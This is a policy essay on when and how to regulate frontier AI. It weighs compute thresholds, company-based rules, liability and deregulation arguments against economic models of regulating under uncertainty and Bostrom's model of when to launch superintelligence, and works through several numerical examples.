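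Ball had changed his position before Mythos. The release of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, convinced him that serious risks could arrive soon. It came within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments. In 2025 he supported SB 53, California's lighter successor bill. In June 2026 he wrote that the administration was right that something must be done about catastrophic risk, and apologised for not pushing back harder against colleagues who dismissed it. The apology did not concern SB 1047. He still opposes pauses and bans, as he explained that spring in an essay titled *2023*, after the year he formed his views. He thinks an AI could not take over the world by intelligence alone, because it would also need capital, experiments and knowledge that nobody has written down, but he accepts that people could misuse AI with catastrophic results.

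### What compute thresholds measure

Ball also objected to how SB 1047 selected the models it covered, which was mainly by training compute. This is the number of simple calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, that go into training a model. Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold but below the American ones.

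| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ operations | The developer had to report to the government |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a frontier model, and the strictest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue |

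Compute has advantages as a trigger for regulation. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and that regulators can define and measure it fairly easily. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also automatically exempts small developers.

However, a fixed compute threshold captures more models as computing gets cheaper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. No model had crossed 10²⁶ operations when the executive order adopted that threshold in October 2023, but Grok 3 crossed it 16 months later. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.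 By then the rule would cover many models that are far behind the frontier.

The same number also misses capable models that need little training compute. Developers can produce these by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) or by letting a model do more computation each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. A model that reasons at length or tries many answers might need only 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

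In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, even though it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The final bill also exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

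Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems. Raising it exempts more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it covers more of both.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run after a failure. If a model keeps learning after its release, all of its everyday use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another, and companies would have a reason to manipulate their counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

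These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but they don't necessarily justify abandoning compute thresholds. Ansari considers thresholds useful for a first screening, after which regulators need other ways to oversee how people run the models. Regulators can also update the thresholds. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a new law, whereas California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Frequent updates would help account for rising compute, but would help much less with capabilities that developers add after training.

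### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that build frontier models. The rules might apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute passes a threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers in roughly this way, because their products change too quickly for lawmakers to list.

This would avoid deciding where one model ends and another begins. It would also cover dangers that arise before a release, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a company using an unreleased model to automate its own research. Ball added in June 2026 that a law built around fixed models might accidentally outlaw models that learn continuously and differ from user to user. Of these policy writers, Ball comes closest to Goertzel's worry about closing off forms of AI that do not yet exist, but responds by redrafting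 the rule rather than rejecting regulation.

Spending is an imperfect proxy too. A small company could distil a dangerous model from a larger one while spending far less than the threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them. Under the revenue test in the state laws, a laboratory with billions in investment but nothing to sell would escape the strictest duties. A combination of tests would probably work better than any single test, but it would be more complicated.

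A company-based trigger doesn't settle what the companies must do. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. By June 2026 he was also open to making certification mandatory for the largest laboratories. The certifiers would audit whether each company follows its own safety plan, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to write a better standard.

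Ball has a stake in such audits because they would apply to OpenAI, his new employer. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was preparing for a stock market listing when it hired him. However, the basic proposal predates his job there by more than a year.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, adopts much of this idea. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that it would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would also judge whether each developer's precautions are adequate. But the draft would not force developers to follow the auditors' advice. The campaign group ARI objects that no law or current proposal requires a frontier developer's precautions to be adequate for the risks.

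### Laws that last too long

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers usually can't easily correct their mistakes, which makes waiting more important. This is partly because people who make a living from complying with a statute have a reason to defend it. Bad rules can also spread. California's flammability standard for furniture became in effect a national one, and sofas across the country came to contain flame retardants that may be toxic.

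Ball's version of this argument concerns open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He told 80,000 Hours that it could stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, and that early regulation might cripple it. He also said that open source might turn out to be terrible. His point was that a law could settle the question before anyone knows whether open source is good or bad.

Like the International Center for Law & Economics, Dickinson and Frazier recommend expiry dates and reviews. They also suggest "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the responsible agency can enforce it. These clauses prevent pointless paperwork, but they also make it easy for a legislature that dislikes the law to stop it by never funding the agency. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will adopt such measures, because voters reward visible action more than careful revision. They conclude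 that doing nothing may be the best option.

But doing nothing also lets companies and habits become entrenched. By June 2026 Ball was warning that restrictions on new models could cause a market panic well beyond AI, because investment in nuclear energy, natural gas and batteries depended partly on expected demand from AI companies. He meant this as a criticism of the restrictions, but it also illustrates how delay raises the economic cost of regulation, since far fewer industries depended on AI when SB 1047's supporters first asked for rules.

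Users also come to depend on a model. After the government withdrew Fable, Ball complained to The Cognitive Revolution that users' AI "literally became dumber in the last week". People would presumably object much more to losing a model they had used for years.

A law that bars AI regulation can last as long as a regulation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium. *Radical Optionality* notes that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the moratorium once it was in force. The objection that legislatures rarely correct their mistakes therefore applies to the moratorium as much as to early AI statutes.

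### Allowing by default and paying for harm afterwards

*Radical Optionality* describes Adam Thierer's permissionless innovation as an approach in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards, without adding special rules for AI.

Dickinson and Frazier explain how existing law could handle harms from AI. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a court can apply defamation law. If a self-driving machine injures someone, the court can ask whether the manufacturer designed it badly or the operator was careless. Judges can apply broad standards such as "reasonable care" to machines that no legislature has imagined, and trials uncover facts about what went wrong. This approach seems sensible for most uses of AI, and it avoids the need to predict every danger.

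Liability works much less well for irreversible harm. A court can order a company to pay for a damaged car, but it cannot undo a pandemic, and no company could pay for one. Ball was not reassured by the argument that a terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic would be legally liable, and told Wiblin sarcastically that he looked forward to suing them.

*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) partly meets this objection by limiting the argument. Frazier defends permissionless innovation for what he calls "Boring AI" but would accept intervention against proven risks at the frontier. How much this exception helps depends on what counts as proof. Regulators could act before anyone gets hurt if it is enough for a test to show that a model can break into critical systems, but if proof requires actual injuries, the exception comes too late for the harms that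 matter most. Frazier wrote this in January, a few months before Mythos made the question more urgent.

Koonin (2026) also separates everyday uses of AI from frontier development, but argues that only the uses are broadly feasible to regulate, because frontier development is global and a government would have trouble verifying that its rivals were following the same rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against treating rules on uses as a light form of regulation, since they can burden developers indirectly by discouraging customers from adopting AI.

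### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Koonin's concern about rivals leads to an argument that has dominated American politics, which is that a country that regulates AI will lose the race to one that does not. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes probably the strongest case against it. The article accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation fails to achieve it. Abiri calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says that it rests on three assumptions:

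1. Moving faster gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Regulation seriously slows innovation.
3. A country that races ahead without safeguards becomes more secure.

Abiri disputes that a lead in AI would last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures date from early 2025, but the argument depends only on AI capabilities spreading quickly. A country that gives up safeguards to move faster will soon lose its lead, and its rivals will have the dangerous capabilities too.

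Abiri also denies that rules must slow innovation, arguing that clear ones reduce legal uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. That example shows how regulation can redirect an industry, but not that an AI safety rule would have similar results. Car regulators also knew much more about exhaust fumes than anyone knows about future AI.

Abiri expects deregulation to make online disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, and later to give small groups access to biological weapons. In the long term, competing countries, each trying to protect itself, would deploy systems they could not control and make everyone less safe.

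The speed at which AI spreads also weakens the case for regulation in a single country. If a rival can match a dangerous model within months, a domestic rule that keeps the model off the market provides only months of protection. Winter and Bullock similarly doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the overall risk of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would continue the research. A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair vulnerable software, but they would help much less against a danger that nobody knows how to defend against.

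Abiri's argument is therefore strongest against people who want to remove safeguards to win a race. It is weaker against Ball's 2024 position, which rested mostly on how little was known about the risks. But it does show that a country does not necessarily need a treaty before it regulates. If any lead disappears within months anyway, a country that accepts a modest delay for safety may not give up much.

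### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose radical optionality as an alternative to both early regulation and inaction. A government would avoid heavy rules for now but build up the information, staff and legal powers it would need to regulate well later. They think this follows if there is a real chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, if nobody knows what it will be like, if it will eventually need some government oversight, and if preparing for that oversight takes years.

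The proposal is radical mainly in how much it would have the government spend. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, the 5% chance that it helps can justify its cost when so much is at stake. They treat burdens on innovation differently from spending, and want to keep those burdens very small.

They want reporting and transparency duties as soon as possible. They also recommend protecting employees who report dangers, funding CAISI properly and improving security at AI companies. They want agencies rather than legislatures to define which developers a law covers, so that the definition can change quickly. Some of these measures would take companies very little work. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months.

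This answers the argument from ignorance well, and it would have been better preparation for June 2026 than what the American government had. In July, after those events, Bullock (2026) again recommended avoiding over-regulation in the short term, and argued that if the public suddenly demanded action, companies themselves might prefer a government able to regulate competently.

Winter and Bullock's argument does less to reassure people who fear that laws become entrenched. They admit that a government with new regulatory tools may look for reasons to use them. They propose oversight by elected politicians, but this may not reassure people who think those politicians are the problem. Giving agencies more flexibility also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court has recently limited how much rule-making power Congress can delegate.

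For people who fear catastrophe, the proposal's main weakness is that it does not specify when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock would regulate once it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but Ball and the supporters of SB 1047 disagreed about exactly that. Winter and Bullock also leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. That worry is reasonable, but without such an expansion, a well-informed agency might see a disaster coming and have no clear authority to stop it. Governments can also lose their expertise much faster than they acquire it, as the stop-work order at CAISI shows.

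*Radical Optionality* mentions one device that could help, the if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. A legislature could decide now that developers must meet strict security requirements if a test shows their models can carry out a major cyberattack. This would settle much of the dispute over timing in advance. But lawmakers would have to choose the right test before they fully understand the danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can yet do this for properties such as a tendency to deceive. Choosing a test seems more practical for cyberattacks, where testers can at least observe whether a model gets into the system.

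## Economic models of regulating while still learning

The dispute between Ball and the supporters of SB 1047 was partly about when evidence of danger would arrive. Economists have modelled the choice of whether to hold back a technology that might be dangerous, and their advice depends mainly on how the evidence arrives. A government has a good reason to hold the technology back for a while if the danger becomes clearer with time, but waiting provides no new evidence if the danger appears only when people use the technology.

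### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being good, in which case it yields 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it yields nothing and does a single irreversible harm of 150. Both the gains and the harm are proportional to how widely people deploy it, and nobody knows at the start whether the technology is good.

Deploying it fully at once brings an expected gain of 18 and an expected harm of 15:

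(0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 150) = 3

The value of waiting one period depends on what people learn in the meantime. If waiting alone is enough to learn whether the technology is good, the government approves it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If people learn nothing by waiting, deploying in the second period would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so the government never approves the technology and waiting is worth 0.

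The government could also allow deployment at one-tenth scale first. The first period is then worth (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 15) = −0.6. If the government learns from this period whether the technology is good, it can allow full deployment only when it is, which adds 9 for a total of 8.4.

| First period | What reveals the truth | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | Use, but too late to prevent the harm | 3 |
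| Wait | Time | 9 |
| Wait | Nothing | 0 |
| Deploy at one-tenth scale | Use | 8.4 |

The value of 9 from waiting is entirely option value, because it comes from being able to choose after the news arrives, and the same delay would be worth nothing if no news came.

The small trial does well because it is as informative as full use but can do only a tenth of the harm. If the government learned nothing from the trial, it would leave the technology at one-tenth scale, and the whole plan would be worth only 0.3. If even a small release could do as much harm as full use, for example because one stolen copy of a model is enough to start a pandemic, the trial would be worth 0.9 − 15 + 9 = −5.1.

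### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the case in which people learn about the danger only through the passage of time. In their model, each sector of the economy can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after finding that they harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since people can do more harm with a more capable system.

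In this model no news is good news. Let μ be the believed probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. As long as nothing happens, the belief falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the probability that a disaster will ever happen, at 20%. They set λ, its yearly arrival rate, at 0.05, so a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. It falls at this pace no matter how few sectors use the technology.

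In the model, the best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and usually speeding up later. In the numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes longer if it improves faster, about 40 years at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years at 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Faster growth puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little, and irreversible damage grows along with the technology. They discount the future at 4% a year, and the total value of a permanent loss depends on the gap between that rate and the rate at which the loss grows. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% adds up to 1 ÷ 0.014, or about 71. If it grows at 3.8%, it adds up to 1 ÷ 0.002, or 500.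 The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the damage keeps growing forever and nobody finds a remedy. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the gains, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt the technology faster.

The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a regulator can delay its use without slowing its development. It therefore leaves out the main harm that opponents of early regulation worry about. The model is a better guide to keeping AI out of particular uses than to restricting how developers train it. According to Business and Finance, Acemoglu signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the paper does not model such a pause.

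Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption without correcting the order. Where regulators cannot tailor taxes to each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely. Bryan and Teodoridis apply this to nuclear plants, which would not use AI until its use in less dangerous industries had shown that people could control it.

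### Learning through use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. If AI is harmful, the chance of detecting the harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted, so without adoption nobody learns whether AI is harmful.

The chance to learn from adoption favours speed when people can reverse it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4 per period. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop using it. There is a 70% chance that it isn't and they gain another 1 in the second period. If they discount that period by a tenth, this chance is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 today. The total is 0.43,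 so a government should adopt AI even though it expects a loss at first.

Gans compares the best level of AI adoption in the first period with what that level would be if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who, on present knowledge, expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
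| Learning in the laboratory, over time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the need for real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is true if adoption can be reversed, but if it can't, even an optimist who can learn only through use should start more slowly.

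Gans's assumption about detection also weakens the case for small trials. In the two-period example, a trial at one-tenth scale would have only a 10% chance of revealing the harm. The best first step would be to deploy at 80% scale. That loses 4.8 in the first period, brings 9 in the second, and leaves an expected loss of 0.6 from expanding the technology when its harm has gone undetected. The total is 3.6, only slightly better than the 3 from deploying fully at once.

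Small trials probably reveal more about some dangers than others. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for medicines and physical products, but less well where the effects depend on how people respond. It would be hard to predict in a laboratory whether AI will make students lose motivation or give them a better way to learn. But testers can look for some dangerous skills before release, such as Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Learning about dangerous skills through use would also do the most harm.

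Knowing about a harm helps little if there is nothing safer to switch to. Gans warns that commercial pressure and scientists' incentives can concentrate research on a few AI architectures, so that if one proves harmful, the alternatives are too far behind to replace it. Gans recommends public funding for neglected architectures, which would protect open-ended development without restricting the leading companies or leaving everything to them.

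### When developers and regulators disagree

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that everyone agrees on the odds. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, and that the regulator cannot tell how optimistic. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who accepts that the risks are real but thinks the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn".

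In their model a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. Small tests are more informative than Gans assumes:

chance of learning = (users in the test ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

Here α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of producing useful information. Developers still tend to test on too many people and release too readily, because they ignore most of the harm to others.

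Economists usually recommend making a company pay for the harm it causes. This works in the model if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a system would earn its developer $500 million and might do $10 billion of harm. If society puts the chance of harm at 10%, it expects a loss of $1 billion. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $100 million, so it releases the system. The regulator could correct for this with an advance tax that is higher for more optimistic developers, but then every developer would have a reason to pretend to be worried.

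Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first permits full release or limits the system to a test group, then approves or withdraws it after the test. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as a voluntary version of the first stage. But if a release is irreversible, test results come too late to help, and the regulator should approve a system only if its expected benefits already exceed its expected harms.

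The first version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), instead found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favoured combining testing with liability. Bryan and Teodoridis also wrote in 2024 that economic theory gave more support to liability than to advance restrictions. The current version of the Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles paper accepts that liability can work well where developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risk. The advice from such models clearly depends on which problem the economist models.

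The case for the two-stage rule also depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to judge every outcome. If that estimate is too pessimistic, the rule will keep useful products off the market, and this will still count as the best result in the model.

### Technology speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it or deploying it more widely, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up increases the benefit to society if the technology is good and the harm if it is bad. The firm learns by doing, as it scales up, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. The two can interact, since a side effect of large-scale use might appear only after several years.

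The regulator sees some of this evidence, and the firm sees at least as much. The firm cares too little about harm compared with gains, perhaps because other people suffer most of the harm or because the firm keeps most of the profit. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge every scheme of taxes, subsidies and prohibitions by how badly society could fare under it, given what the firm might know and prefer. They then select the scheme whose worst case is best. This resembles the maximin rule from the debate over precaution, but they apply it only to what the regulator doesn't know about the firm. They still use ordinary probabilities for whether the technology is harmful.

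The best policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm pays nothing for staying under the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence comes in and leaves it unchanged after bad news. Lowering it would achieve nothing, because the firm cannot undo what it has already built.

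The proof that no scheme offers a better guarantee has two parts. First, the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no scheme can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan would achieve. Second, the speed limit never does worse than that plan. A firm that goes up to the cap carries out the plan exactly, and if it stops short, it has either learned something bad or wants to see what it will learn next, and society has even more reason than the firm to hold back.

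A small example shows why. Suppose the next step up brings 10 if the technology is good and costs society 40 if it is bad, but the firm bears only half the harm. With p as the chance of harm:

firm's expected gain = 10(1 − p) − 20p

society's expected gain = 10(1 − p) − 40p

The firm stops when p exceeds one in three, while society would want it to stop when p exceeds one in five. So whenever the firm stops voluntarily, stopping is also in society's interest. When p is between one in five and one in three, the firm continues against society's interest, and the cap limits how far it can go.

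Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this danger "weak optimism" in *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper that covers only learning by doing. Each step without a disaster makes the firm just confident enough to take another, although society would prefer it to stop. They show that under an ordinary tax on research, the result can be arbitrarily bad. A hard cap prevents this, and because there is no tax below the cap, the firm is free to act on what it learns.

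Other schemes can match the speed limit's guarantee. For example, a regulator might set the same cap but also pay the firm to scale up towards it. The firm would then keep scaling up even after learning something bad. But once the firm was partway there, the regulator would do better to cancel the remaining payments, so that the firm would stop if it had bad news. The firm could foresee this, so it would not rely on being paid. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the schemes with the best guarantee, only the plain speed limit would never give the regulator such a reason to abandon it, whatever happened along the way. The proof assumes that the number of possible technology levels is finite and that the regulator's aims don't change. A new government with different aims could still scrap the cap.

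Slower scaling can also allow more time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as long as this is no easier at larger scales. But in 2024 Bryan and Teodoridis cited growing evidence that more complex AI models might be easier to align and interpret, so a limit on model size could delay the solution to the problem it was meant to address. If they are right, a cap has a drawback that Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model leaves out.

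The guarantee protects a regulator that knows less than the firm, but not one that is badly wrong about the technology. To set the cap, the regulator must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and what it will learn later. It also needs a better measure of scale than training compute. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also say that the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. Someone can therefore accept their argument for speed limits and still think the right limit is far above what any company is doing. Li Gan has separately modelled ceilings and deadlines for AI.

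### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a foreign rival. If another country deployed the technology at once in the two-period example, and any harm crossed borders, waiting would give up an expected gain of 9 and prevent none of the harm. But if the harm stayed in the country that deployed the technology, waiting would become more attractive, because the waiting country could learn from its rival's experience without sharing the risk. AI could do both kinds of harm. An engineered pandemic would spread everywhere, while damage to one country's schools would mostly stay there.

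The regulators in these models also want only what is best for society. Real ones may come to serve the companies they oversee, as Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge. In *Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman warns that rules can shield established firms from competition, citing medieval guilds and American laws that require hospitals to prove a need before expanding. The models of Guerreiro and colleagues and of Koh and Sanguanmoo can't represent this problem because they contain only one developer, with no competitor to keep out. With several developers, someone would have to divide the permitted scale among them, and the largest would probably argue for shares based on current size.

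Regulators can also become much too confident if they overestimate how quickly a disaster would appear. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 8%. But if such disasters take 100 years on average to appear, the correct figure is still 17%.

Gans assumes there are no false alarms. If the one-tenth trial instead gave the wrong result one time in five, whether the technology was good or bad, cancelling good technologies would reduce the trial's value by 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, and expanding harmful ones would reduce it by 0.1 × 0.2 × 135 = 2.7. The value of the trial would fall from 8.4 to 3.9, not much more than the 3 from immediate deployment.

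The initial estimate of the chance of harm matters just as much. Even if the truth is certain to emerge with time, waiting beats full deployment in the two-period example only if the chance of harm is above 6.25%. At 5%, deploying at once is worth 11.5, compared with 9.5 for waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo noted in 2024 that the 25th and 75th percentiles of experts' and forecasters' estimates of the most extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. Estimates that far apart could easily fall on both sides of such a threshold.

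The regulators in these models change their rules as soon as they learn something. A real legislature might leave a restriction in place after the evidence has shown that the technology is safe. In the two-period example, waiting is still better than full deployment as long as the chance that the government lifts the restriction after good news is more than one in three.

But a useful technology lasts much longer than two periods. If it yields 10 in each of 20 periods, deploying at once is worth 180 − 15 = 165, and waiting one period to learn the truth is worth 171. The advantage of waiting is still 6, but a permanent restriction would now lose far more. A 3.5% chance that the government never lifts the restriction is enough to cancel the advantage. If the possible harm were ten times larger, deploying at once would be worth only 30, and waiting would be better unless the chance of a permanent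 restriction exceeded about 82%.

The expiry dates that Dickinson and Frazier recommend would make permanence less likely, but the restriction might then end before the evidence arrived.

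## Models that weigh the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Rules that slow AI also delay any benefits it would bring. The models in the previous section measured those benefits in abstract units, but Nick Bostrom measures them in years of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if they cared only about living long and well. He concludes that they should want it fairly soon, even at a considerable risk that it kills everyone.

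Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a heart patient who will die without surgery and may die during it. Some writers compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison because someone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes.

### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

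Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if

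(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If life after the launch were both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent.

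The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

Comparing averages also ignores how risky a choice is. If launching carried a 97 percent risk of killing everyone at once, the small chance of a very long life would only just make up for this in the average. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this reluctance.

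### How long to wait for safer AI

A government doesn't have to choose between launching now and never launching. It could wait while researchers make AI safer, although some people would die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. Let p be the current risk and r the rate at which it falls. Measured in years of life, waiting brings

gain per year of waiting = 1 + (r × p ÷ m₁)

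loss per year of waiting = m₀ × (1 − p) ÷ m₁

The gain is the year itself plus a better chance of surviving the launch. The loss comes from people who die before they can benefit. The two are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The best time to launch is as soon as the risk is below this level. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the level is 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or 19 percent. In the table below, the waiting times are from Bostrom's paper and the second column follows from the formula.

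| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour short waits, because AI soon becomes safe enough in the first case, while in the second waiting achieves little and people keep dying. If safety work reduces the risk by 1 percent of its current level each year, people who face a 50 percent risk should launch AI at once, because another year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point.

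The model probably overstates how many people would die during a wait of a few years. It assumes a constant death rate, which is 2.5 percent a year if people have 40 years of life left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the 19 percent in the table would be about 6 percent. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but people who face a high initial risk should still wait longer than the table suggests.

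Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, also usually favours waiting. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never from 97 percent to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. Discounting matters much less when safety progress is fast, because the wait is short anyway.

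However, discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner. At a 3 percent discount rate, with risk starting at 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 11.3 years if life is equally good afterwards and 6.7 years if it is twice as good. The latter rises to 8.4 years if people also value each additional year of life a little less than the one before.

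### Pausing late

Researchers cannot yet study superintelligence directly, so Bostrom also models development in two phases. In the first, nobody has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, and safety research makes moderate progress. In the second, developers have such a system but have not released it widely. He assumes safety research then advances very quickly for some weeks or months and quickly for about another year, before slowing as the easier problems run out.

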